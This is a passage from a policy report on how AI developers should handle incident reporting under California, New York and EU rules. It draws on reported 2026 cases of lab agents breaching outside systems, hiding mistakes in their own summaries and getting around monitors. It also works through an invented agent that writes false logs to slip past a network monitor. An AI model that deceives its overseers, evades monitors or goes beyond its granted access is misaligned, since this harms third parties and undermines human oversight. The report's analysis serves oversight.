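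All of those limits concern the 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. No deadline was running in the 44 to 74 days before that, so OpenAI could have taken much longer to notice without missing one. New York's reasonable-belief test would not have changed this, because a company has probably not learned a fact if nobody there has read the record of it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April. It had searched more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to Hardwareluxx. The earliest breach had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic might never have found it without a competitor's accident. OpenAI also discovered its agents' behaviour by chance, since Küsters reports that its monitoring system missed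 it and an unrelated outage brought it to light.

Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched and found three, which it then had to explain to the public and to regulators. A company that never searched its old logs would have had nothing to report and missed no deadline. Starting the deadline at the incident instead would be unfair to a company that could not have known about it, and would make many reports late before anyone could write them.

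For now, the only pressure to detect incidents quickly comes from other duties, such as a large developer's duty to follow its own published framework. But a framework can be so vague about monitoring that it is hard to violate.

### What the companies are known to have reported

A spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission about the Hugging Face incident, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. On 31 July, officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's first contact was therefore within the five-day limit on either count, but it may not have been a formal initial report with the contents the Code requires.

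In September the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when it had arrived. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) links that report to events on DseWiki, a German website for developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit flaws in the site. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month, states that OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the events on DseWiki. The report the Commission confirmed was therefore probably about Hugging Face.

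Euractiv also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If OpenAI is right, there was no breach to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which alone does not trigger the Code's reporting requirement. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which is consistent with the company reporting only its worst known case.

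| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | Report to the AI Office | Report to Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Confirmed, date not public | Nothing public |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Commission informed; no formal report confirmed | Nothing public |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | Nothing public | Nothing public |
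| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Not public | None by 18 September | Nothing public |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Not public | None, according to Euractiv | Nothing public |

The last column does not rule out that either company filed a report in California. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so Cal OES could have received several without the public knowing. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, may help. A total of zero would be the most informative, because it would show that neither company had filed.

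Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office has since gone beyond the companies' own reports and investigated both developers. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the developers had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin is relaying the Euronews report, which she notes her own outlet had not verified. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed that the Office sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use, but she did not name the recipients. In mid-October the Commission was still only gathering information and had found no infringement.

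### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The Associated Press reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit also seeks damages, according to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*.

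None of these accounts mentions SB 53, so the attorney general does not seem to rely on it. He may have left it out because the reporting duty probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and because a penalty of up to $1 million per violation would matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, whereas a court order could change how it tests its models. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk seems closer to his allegations, but he can challenge the same statements under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that they concerned catastrophic risk. The apparent absence of a claim for failing to report is also weak evidence about Cal OES, because OpenAI may have filed a report or the attorney general may doubt that it had to.

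Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. Barmann reports that the complaint alleges the company lost control of its agents in tests more than 80 times. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says that OpenAI has admitted this, and that the known attacks include alleged access to government databases with sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims. Even if they are all true, SB 53 may not have required a single report, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A state would surely want to know about 80 such failures at one company.

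The attorney general had to look for the details himself, so he opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. His office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and the complaint describes the response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. With an SB 53 report on each incident, the state would have known much earlier which questions to ask, though it would still have lacked the details, since the law requires only a few lines.

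OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. He said that since July OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations. In the published versions of his statement, he does not dispute the figure of 80 or mention a report to Cal OES.

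## One internal process for all three regimes

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles incidents under both California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice. It is the company's published framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. The section on incidents lists the sources of warnings, including automated monitoring, employees, customers' support tickets, regulators and the press. Response teams investigate and contain the incident, and the company then analyses whether any law requires a report. The section does not name the person who makes that decision or set a time limit for it.

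### What developers have published

Under OpenAI's framework, the company first decides that an incident is reportable, then gathers information from the investigation and reports "within the required deadlines". This order works for California's 15 days but could cause problems in New York, where the 72 hours can start before the developer has decided whether the incident is reportable. A developer that waits for that decision before preparing its report may have little time left to write it.

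The framework summarises a longer internal plan for AI safety incidents, which may fill these gaps. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, some of which may be reportable too. The attack on Hugging Face was both kinds of incident, and in such cases each team can easily assume that the other has contacted the lawyers.

Anthropic has published a similar document for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers sabotage by AI, loss of control and the company's response to safety incidents.

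Developers have good reason to be vague in these documents, because their commitments are legally binding, as Kodama and Chen point out. A developer that promised to assess every warning within four hours and once took five would have broken the law, even if the warning was a false alarm. Exact times are safer in an internal procedure.

New York may require a more specific description than California. Its act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" critical safety incidents, whereas SB 53 only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster treat the two requirements as identical, but Kodama and Chen think New York's requires more detail, and the wording supports them. A developer could meet New York's requirement by publishing the job title of the person who decides and the order of the steps, without publishing a time for each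 step.

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which adds a procedure for telling the public about misalignment, along with reports on six cases. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anybody outside the company. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no timetable for complex cases, which would have included the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

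This procedure is voluntary and concerns publicity, so it would be a mistake to use its timetable for legal reports. Six business days are at least eight calendar days, and 12 are at least 16, which is longer than even California allows. The procedure also gives the most serious cases the most time, while the Code gives some of them the least. Delaying publicity makes sense because details of an unfixed weakness could help an attacker, but a confidential report to an authority carries much less of that risk.

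The two procedures also depend on different judgments. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether to publish it. They can judge what is useful to other researchers, but an event of no scientific interest may still be legally reportable.

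The label an event gets on the first day can therefore determine whether a lawyer ever hears of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how OpenAI distinguished an event that had security consequences for a third party from another, apparently its agents' use of DseWiki, that looked to the company like a research finding. OpenAI also said that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. But The Next Web points out that the company had signed the Code, which sets reporting deadlines for some of the same events.

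### One rule for everyone, or three decisions

A developer could report every event that meets any of the three definitions to all three authorities by the shortest deadline. Alternatively, it could investigate each event once and make a separate legal decision for each authority.

The best argument for the uniform rule is that it leaves little room for wishful thinking. A company that decides case by case will often do so just before a product launch, when everyone involved would prefer not to report. OpenAI's record in 2026 partly supports this worry, since Euractiv inferred from the missing reports that the company was reading "serious incident" narrowly. A rule adopted before that pressure arises is harder to bend. It is also simple enough for a tired engineer to follow in the middle of the night, and if one authority sends its copy of a report to another, the second will find nothing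 new in it.

The rule would produce many more reports, though. Mother Jones, citing Axios, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails during internal testing. Most are not known to have caused tangible harm, and many would meet none of the definitions. But a model that bypasses a monitor may have deceived its developer, so a company that always chose the widest reading could end up reporting thousands of these incidents.

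A more basic problem is that the authorities ask different questions. If a man took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to, the uniform rule would require the developer to report his death to both Cal OES and the AI Office. The developer would have to leave the reasons blank on the Californian form or claim a loss of control that it does not believe happened.

Separate decisions avoid this, because each authority receives only what its law covers. They also let the developer use the time each law allows. A report sent to Cal OES on the tenth day can explain what happened, while one sent on the second day may contain little more than the date of the incident and a tentative explanation.

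If three groups of lawyers decide separately whether to report an incident, they can still be arguing when New York's deadline passes. They may also describe the same event in three ways, or each may conclude that another group should report it.

Separate decisions are still the better design, provided the developer borrows two features of the uniform rule. It should make all three decisions by the shortest plausible deadline, even if it files some reports later. It should also file by default once an event reaches the person who decides, unless that person signs a written reason not to. If nobody decides in time, the developer may then file an unnecessary report but won't miss a required one.

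### The steps and their legal basis

No law prescribes the whole process below. The last column shows which parts are legally required and which are only sensible. The suggested times leave a developer most of New York's 72 hours to investigate and draft the report.

| Step | Suggested time | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log the warning | At once | The Code requires signatories to track incidents and review outside sources. California requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel. |
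| Check for danger to life | Within 1 hour | Both states require an emergency notice within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. |
| Answer the factual questions | Within 4 hours | Nothing |
| Calculate provisional deadlines | Within 6 hours | The deadlines are binding, but no law requires a developer to calculate them early. |
| Call the named decision-maker | Within 6 hours | The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing their response. It does not require one person to decide on reports. |
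| Keep one factual record | From the first hour | The Code lists nine items to document and requires reports to note missing information. |
| Decide, then file in order of deadline | At least 12 hours before each deadline | The reports themselves |
| Compare the draft with earlier filings and public statements | Before each filing | Nothing, but both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. |
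| Update, close and keep the record | Until closure, then at least five years | The Code requires further reports and five years' retention. Amended reports are optional in the states. |

### From the first warning to a provisional deadline

Every warning should go into the same log, whichever team receives it. The log should record both when the warning arrived and when a person first read it, because the two times can be a weekend apart and a dispute over New York's deadline could depend on the difference.

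Staff should not have to decide whether an event is serious before they mention it. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has a good rule for employees who are unsure whether they have seen misconduct: "tell us anyway". The same rule would suit customers and outside evaluators. An evaluator may be the first to notice that a model is hiding something, so its contract should include a phone number that someone answers at night. If the evaluator saves the finding for its final report, the developer may learn of it a month late.

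California requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. According to Kodama and Chen, the developer must give monthly updates on its investigation to any employee who uses the channel. That is fast enough for a complaint about a misleading safety report, but the developer should enter a message about a death in the incident log the same day, without anything that identifies the sender.

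Next, the person on duty should check, without waiting for a lawyer, whether somebody could die or suffer serious injury if the company does nothing. If so, they need the authority to call the police and shut down the model without asking anyone. The company should repeat the check whenever it learns something important, because an incident that first looked harmless may turn out to be dangerous.

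An engineer then answers the following questions with "yes", "no", "suspected" or "unknown":

1. Has anybody died, been injured or become ill?
2. Did the model do something that its instructions or limits did not allow, and can we stop it now?
3. Did it hide anything from the people or software supervising it?
4. Was it taking a test at the time, and did we design that test to see whether it would hide things?
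5. Did anybody, including the model, copy or change the weights?
6. Did anybody, including the model, get into a computer or account without permission?
7. What has stopped working or been damaged, what will it cost, and can it be restored?
8. Did the model's output cause many people to lose a job, a service or a benefit?
9. Which version of the model was it, who built it and where, and can customers use it or a close relative of it?

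These questions deliberately don't mention any law. An engineer asked whether an event is a "critical safety incident" will probably say no, because the phrase suggests something as dramatic as an explosion, but can easily say whether the model hid something. An event should go to the decision-maker if the answer to any of the questions about harm, concealment, weights or access is "yes", "suspected" or "unknown".

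With tens of thousands of events, software will have to make many of the initial assessments. That is acceptable as long as people check a sample of the events it dismisses, because a model that has learned to mislead one monitor may also mislead this software.

The company then works out when each report would be due if the event turned out to be reportable. It should count from the earliest moment that an authority could reasonably treat as the start of the reporting period, and argue for a later start only if it has to defend its timing.

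### Who decides

The Code offers some guidance on who should decide whether to report an incident. Its example structure assigns the management of serious incidents to executives who also run research or products, and risk monitoring to at least one executive who does not. The people who run research and products are the right ones to contain an incident because they know the systems. But someone about to release a model has a reason to conclude that its failure isn't reportable, so a chief risk officer or general counsel is better placed to make that decision.

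That person needs a deputy, preferably on another continent, and both need authority to file without approval from the chief executive or the board. At least one of the three contacts in a large developer's New York registration should be the decision-maker or the deputy. Otherwise an official who calls with a question may reach someone who has never seen the report.

Corporate structure can complicate a single process. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for OpenAI's compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC for compliance in California. If engineers at an American company discover a breach on Monday and tell their Irish colleagues on Thursday, the Irish company could argue that it became aware only on Thursday. The AI Office would have good reason to reject this, since a group could otherwise delay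 any deadline by sharing information slowly. Both companies should have access to the same log.

The default to report needs a fixed cutoff, set at 12 hours before a provisional deadline. If the decision-maker has not signed a reason against reporting by then, the person on duty files a short report with the facts so far and a note that the company has not finished its assessment.

### One record and several reports

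All the reports should draw on a single factual record that separates what the developer knows, what it suspects and what it doesn't know. For example, network records may show that the agent connected to an outside server, while it may be only a suspicion that the agent sent the developer's code there. Each entry needs a source and a time. When a suspicion is confirmed or disproved, the team should reclassify it and leave the old entry visible, so that a reader can see what the developer believed on any given day.

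Legal advice belongs in a separate document from the facts. A court may protect a lawyer's opinion on whether an event is reportable from disclosure, but it will generally not protect the facts. Mixing the two in one file can lead to a long dispute over which pages the other side may read.

Before the company files a report, one person should compare every draft with what the company has already said, including in earlier incident reports, published transparency reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. Suppose the company stated in its last summary that its monitors reliably detect unauthorised network access. A report that a model evaded them for three weeks would not make that statement dishonest, but the company could not repeat it in the next summary. If the reviewer finds a conflict an hour before the deadline, the company should file on time and state in the report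 that it is checking the discrepancy.

Closing an incident for one authority does not close it for the others. A developer may have nothing left to tell New York but still owe the AI Office a final report. The decision-maker should therefore close the file only after checking the developer's obligations to each authority, and should write down what new facts would reopen it.

Signatories of the Code may have to tell the AI Office about a near miss even if it doesn't require an incident report. Before they put a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a Model Report, which includes their justification for accepting the model's risks. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples. Signatories must give the AI Office access to the updated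 report within five business days of approving it.

### A deceptive model, hour by hour

Deception is the hardest kind of event to classify. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists two cases from OpenAI's September reports. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models in training had added instructions to their own summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user. On 9 August, it discovered that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries. ITPro reports that these instructions were meant to make the model disregard its normal constraints.

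Neither case is clearly reportable. In the July case, the models hid things from the user, while the state laws cover only deception of the developer. In the August case, the model was escaping its developer's constraints, but that doesn't prove it deceived anybody. OpenAI published both cases on 16 September, 69 days after it discovered the July case and 38 days after it discovered the August one. If either had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it.

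In this invented case, the model clearly targets the developer. A company in San Francisco uses an unreleased model as an agent to write software. The company trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and a team in Manhattan helped build it. The company has signed the Code. Monitoring software reads the agent's logs and blocks the agent if it tries to use the internet. All times are Pacific.

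| Time | What the company learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 April 2027, 10:00 | An engineer notices that 14 log entries since 18 March describe offline tests. Network records show connections to an outside server at the same moments. | Logs the warning. |
| Hour 1 | Nobody appears to be in danger. The agent is still running. | Cuts off the agent's network access, saves its logs and records why no emergency notice is necessary yet. |
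| Hour 4 | The agent was doing ordinary work and not taking a test. The traffic was encrypted, so nobody knows what it contained. | Calls the decision-maker. Sets provisional deadlines of Friday 9 April for New York, Sunday 11 April for the AI Office and Wednesday 21 April for California, all at 10:00. |
| Hour 26 | The logging software was working properly. The agent's written reasoning includes a plan to stop the monitor from blocking it. | Moves the deception from "suspected" to "known". |
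| Hour 48 | The contents of the traffic are still unknown. | Decides to report to New York. |
| Hour 54 | Nothing new | Files with the DFS office on Thursday at 16:00. |
| Hour 96 | The agent only downloaded software packages that company policy prohibits. No weights, code or personal data left the network. | Amends the New York report. Decides not to report to the AI Office. |
| Hour 144 | Nothing new | Files with Cal OES on Monday 12 April. |

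In New York, the doubt is about whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, as the law requires. The company could argue that it had no reasonable belief of this until it knew what the agent had sent, in which case the 72 hours would start on Saturday at the earliest. But the company relies on the monitor to stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server, and the agent had been evading that monitor during ordinary work for almost three weeks. Whatever the agent had sent, the safeguard was weaker than the company had thought. On that view, the facts supported a reasonable belief by Wednesday at noon, and possibly on Tuesday morning.

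If the company had waited until it knew how serious the event was, it would have missed the provisional deadline by 24 hours. A report on Thursday could be accurate and very short:

> From 18 March to 6 April, an AI agent we use internally wrote false log entries that hid internet connections from our monitoring software. We do not yet know what data the agent sent or received. We know of no injuries. We are reporting this because we rely on the monitoring software to stop a model from copying itself outside our network.

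California's definition is identical, so the company cannot reasonably call the event a critical safety incident in New York and deny that it is one in California on the same facts. But California gives the company more time to report, and by waiting until Monday it can tell Cal OES what the agent downloaded and how it evaded the monitor. If Saturday's findings had led the company to conclude that the risk had not increased after all, it could have decided not to report to Cal OES, but it should also have amended its New York report to include that conclusion.

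Reporting to the AI Office is a different question, because nothing on the Code's list of harms occurred. While the traffic was unexplained, the agent might have been sending out its own weights, which would probably have been a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Code requires a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", and an unexplained connection alone does not make theft of the weights likely. If Saturday's evidence had shown that weights had left the network, the company would have had one day left before its provisional deadline, so it should have had a draft ready. If it still had not explained the traffic by Sunday morning, a short precautionary report would have been the safer choice, since the Code accepts incomplete reports.

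### A decision not to report

The company's record of its decision about the AI Office might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | No serious incident report to the AI Office. The general counsel made this decision on Saturday 10 April 2027 at 15:00. |
| Known | The agent hid 14 connections from the monitor and downloaded prohibited software packages. No weights, code or personal data left the network. |
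| Suspected | The agent would have hidden more connections if its work had required them. |
| Unknown | Whether the version that customers use would behave in the same way |
| Reasons | There was no death, injury, damage or other listed harm. The agent did not enter anybody else's systems. The decision does not depend on the fact that the model is unreleased. |
| Best argument for reporting | The agent defeated a security control, so the AI Office might call this a serious breach of our own network. |
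| What would change the decision | Evidence of harm, of data leaving the network, or of similar behaviour in the version that customers use |
| Other authorities | Report to the DFS office on 8 April and amendment on 10 April. Report to Cal OES planned for 12 April. |
| Next steps | Test the released version by 16 April, then decide whether to update its Model Report. |

The entry for the best opposing argument is the most useful one, though a busy lawyer will want to skip it. A record that gives arguments for only one side looks as if somebody wrote it to justify a decision the company had already made.

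Neither California nor New York requires a record like this. The Code comes closer, since signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation and show them to the AI Office on request. Deciding that a model's deception was not serious enough to report is arguably one of these key decisions.

A good record will not excuse a developer that wrongly decides not to report an incident. In the New York State Senate's text, the exemption for good-faith statements does not cover a failure to report. But the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a developer that weighed the evidence and made a mistake has a better case for a low penalty than one that never considered whether to report. To support that argument with the record, the developer will probably have to show it to the other side, even if a lawyer wrote it, so the general counsel should write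 it with that reader in mind.

Most decisions not to report will be easier than this one. After OpenAI's agents used the German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". When an event meets no definition on any reading, one line in the log is enough. A developer can also make a single decision for a group of similar events, such as the 27 altered summaries, if it checks that none of them caused harm and reconsiders the decision when the pattern changes.

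### Deadlines under other laws

A report under an AI law does not replace reports under other laws, and New York's act states that its duties are cumulative. In the example, if personal data had left the network, the company might also have had to notify a European data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this notice within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. California and New York generally give companies 30 days to notify residents whose personal information was exposed.

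Some technology companies, including cloud providers, also have duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. In the United States, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and must not unreasonably delay that decision.

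The decision-maker should add these deadlines to the provisional list in the first six hours, because other teams usually handle them. The investor disclosure needs the closest check against the other drafts. It becomes public as soon as the company files it, so Cal OES, the DFS office and the AI Office can compare it with the confidential reports they received.

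## Reporting too much and reporting too little

A developer that files a report whenever it is in doubt protects itself from penalties. But if every developer does this, the authorities may receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones. Conversely, a developer may stay silent because a report would hurt it more than a fine. Its choice depends largely on how much filing would hurt it and how likely it is to be caught not reporting.

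### When filing pays

Suppose a company cares only about money and doesn't know whether an event is legally reportable. It will file when

q × p × F > c

Here q is the chance that the event qualifies, p is the chance that an authority discovers and punishes the company's silence, F is the penalty, and c is the cost of filing. Filing is therefore less expensive than silence, on average, when q exceeds c ÷ (p × F).

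Suppose p is 0.5 and c is 50,000 in the relevant currency. These figures are invented, since nobody has yet measured either. With a penalty of 1 million, the maximum in California, the company files if the event has more than a 10% chance of qualifying. With a penalty of 15 million, the lower of the EU's two ceilings, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. The company would therefore report an event with a 1% chance of qualifying in the EU, but not one with a 5% chance in California.

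A filing cost of 50,000 might cover staff and lawyers' time, but a report can also prompt an investigation, help a claimant in court or embarrass the company if it leaks. Only the harm that filing adds should count, because a bereaved family may sue anyway. If a report adds a 5% chance of losing 10 million, the expected cost of filing rises by 500,000 to 550,000, and the Californian threshold becomes 110%. The company would then expect to lose more by filing than by not filing, even if it were certain that the law required a report.

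| Cost of filing | Chance that silence is found and punished | Threshold with a penalty of 1 million | Threshold with a penalty of 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 550,000 | 50% | Never files | 7.3% |
| 550,000 | 5% | Never files | 73% |

On this rule, smaller frontier developers would never file in either state, because they face no civil penalty there.

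Real companies are less calculating than this. Many executives want to obey the law, and few regulators impose the maximum fine. Being caught hiding a death would also cost a company far more than the fine. Even the company with filing costs of 550,000 should report at a threshold of about 1% if it would lose a contract worth 100 million on top of the 1 million fine.

The chance of discovery varies with the kind of incident. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, on text-sharing sites and in a public log at Vanderbilt University. An agent that reaches other people's computers leaves evidence its developer can't delete, but a model that deceives its developer during internal work may leave evidence only in the company's own logs. The authorities would then probably need an employee to tell them.

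That makes whistleblower protection important. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds such protection in most of the frontier AI laws and commitments it compares, but not in the RAISE Act. New York's general labour law protects some employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct, but an engineer would have to work out whether it applies. The engineer's safest choice is therefore to stay silent about the one category of incident that the state laws make reportable before anyone is hurt.

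### What happened with data breaches

The GDPR's duty to report personal data breaches took effect in Britain on 25 May 2018. By September, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which receives the reports, was taking about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In the speech *CBI Cyber Security*, its deputy commissioner, Dipple-Johnstone (2018), said that about a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach was below the reporting threshold. The calls therefore prevented roughly 165 unnecessary reports a week, but this figure doesn't show how many unnecessary reports the ICO received.

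Dipple-Johnstone also complained of overreporting. Some organisations reported a breach just to be transparent or to manage a perceived risk, while others believed they had to report everything. They feared being caught with an unreported breach more than filing an unnecessary report, as the formula would predict.

The ICO received about 14,000 reports in roughly the first year, up from 3,300 the year before, according to Ropes & Gray (2019). It had closed more than 12,000 of them, and only about 17.5% required the organisation to take action. A report can still be necessary when no further action is needed. For example, a hospital that emails a patient's records to the wrong person may have to report it even if it has already fixed the problem. Much of the increase came from the new duty itself, since most organisations had not previously had to report.

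Overreporting to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not prevent late reporting. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) uses freedom of information figures in which 7,340 of the 21,705 breaches notified since May 2018 missed the 72-hour limit. The figures don't show how many of the late notifications had a good excuse.

The GDPR is a useful comparison because, like the AI laws, it requires organisations to report their own failures. The main difference is that the GDPR applies to schools, shops and charities that may never have dealt with a regulator, while the AI laws apply to a small number of companies, most of which have specialist lawyers. AI developers are therefore likely to make fewer reports out of confusion, but their lawyers will also be better at finding reasons not to report.

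### Why more reports can contain less information

American banks must send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this duty mathematically. A bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is criminal. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine only if the government prosecutes a transfer that the bank didn't report, and it pays nothing for reporting an innocent one.

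If fines are too low, the bank stops monitoring. Moderate fines make it monitor and report only suspicious transfers. Very high fines make it report everything, because even an innocent-looking transfer might be criminal. The bank follows the same rule as the developer and reports if the chance of crime, multiplied by the chance of prosecution and the fine, exceeds the cost of filing.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transfers are criminal and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal flags nine criminal transfers and 99 innocent ones. If the bank reports only those 108, one report in 12 concerns a crime. If it reports all 1,000, the proportion falls to one in 100, the rate the government already knew. The reports contain no information about which transfers to investigate, and society is worse off than with no fines because the bank has spent money on monitoring and filing.

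Takáts also examined American data. Banks' reports rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines increased. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Closer supervision therefore doesn't have to produce the useless reports that Takáts feared.

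Reports can also be useful long after anyone first reads them. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division began with a report from a bank or another business under the same law, but 88.6% had at least one such report linked to the main suspect. Investigators seem to use the reports mainly as an archive to search, which can be valuable even if most of the reports are never needed.

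AI incident reports could also serve as an archive. An official who learns that a model evaded one company's monitor could look for similar cases at other companies. The reports would need to describe failures in comparable terms, but the "short and plain statement" that California and New York require may not be comparable across developers.

Banks are a poor guide to how many reports AI companies will file, though. Banks report their customers, and American law protects them from being sued for doing so, whereas an AI developer reports itself. The developer therefore has much more to lose by filing, and should feel less pressure to report everything.

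### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has a voluntary system that receives a great many reports without the threat of penalties for staying silent. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally can't use the report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.

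In terms of the formula, a pilot loses almost nothing by filing a report and may benefit. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is manageable because NASA does not have to decide whether to punish anyone. Its analysts look for hazards, such as a confusing runway sign that several pilots have misread.

The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and aircraft operators must separately notify accident investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. The voluntary system therefore supplements the mandatory one.

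NASA's voluntary reporting system for pilots would be harder to copy for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but one of a handful of frontier developers would be hard to disguise. A regulator's promise not to punish can protect a pilot's licence, but it does little about the lawsuits and share price that an AI company worries about. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to file.

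### Tens of thousands of anomalies

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios story about the events under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, relies on unnamed sources and gives no exact count. The events include escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to bypass monitors. Some attempts failed, and some occurred in tests that resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. The sources expected the total to grow.

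The number is less surprising given how much testing the companies do. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. A separate incident report for each attempt would be of little use, because the experiment was designed to provoke them.

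If these events cause no harm, they can be reportable in California or New York only if they involve deception, so the uncertain ones are attempts to bypass monitors during ordinary work. Suppose a company has 20,000 such attempts, each with a 1% chance of qualifying as deception. Under the first set of costs above, it would report none of them if the penalty were 1 million and all of them if it were 15 million. If the 1% is right, about 200 qualify. The authority would learn of none of those at the lower penalty and would have to find them among 20,000 reports at the higher one.

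The calculation unrealistically treats the legal risk from each event as independent. If a court decided that one way of evading a monitor demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, hundreds of similar events could become reportable at once. California's penalty applies per violation, so 200 unfiled reports might count as 200 violations, with a maximum penalty of $200 million. A company with many similar events therefore has much more reason to report them than a company with only one.

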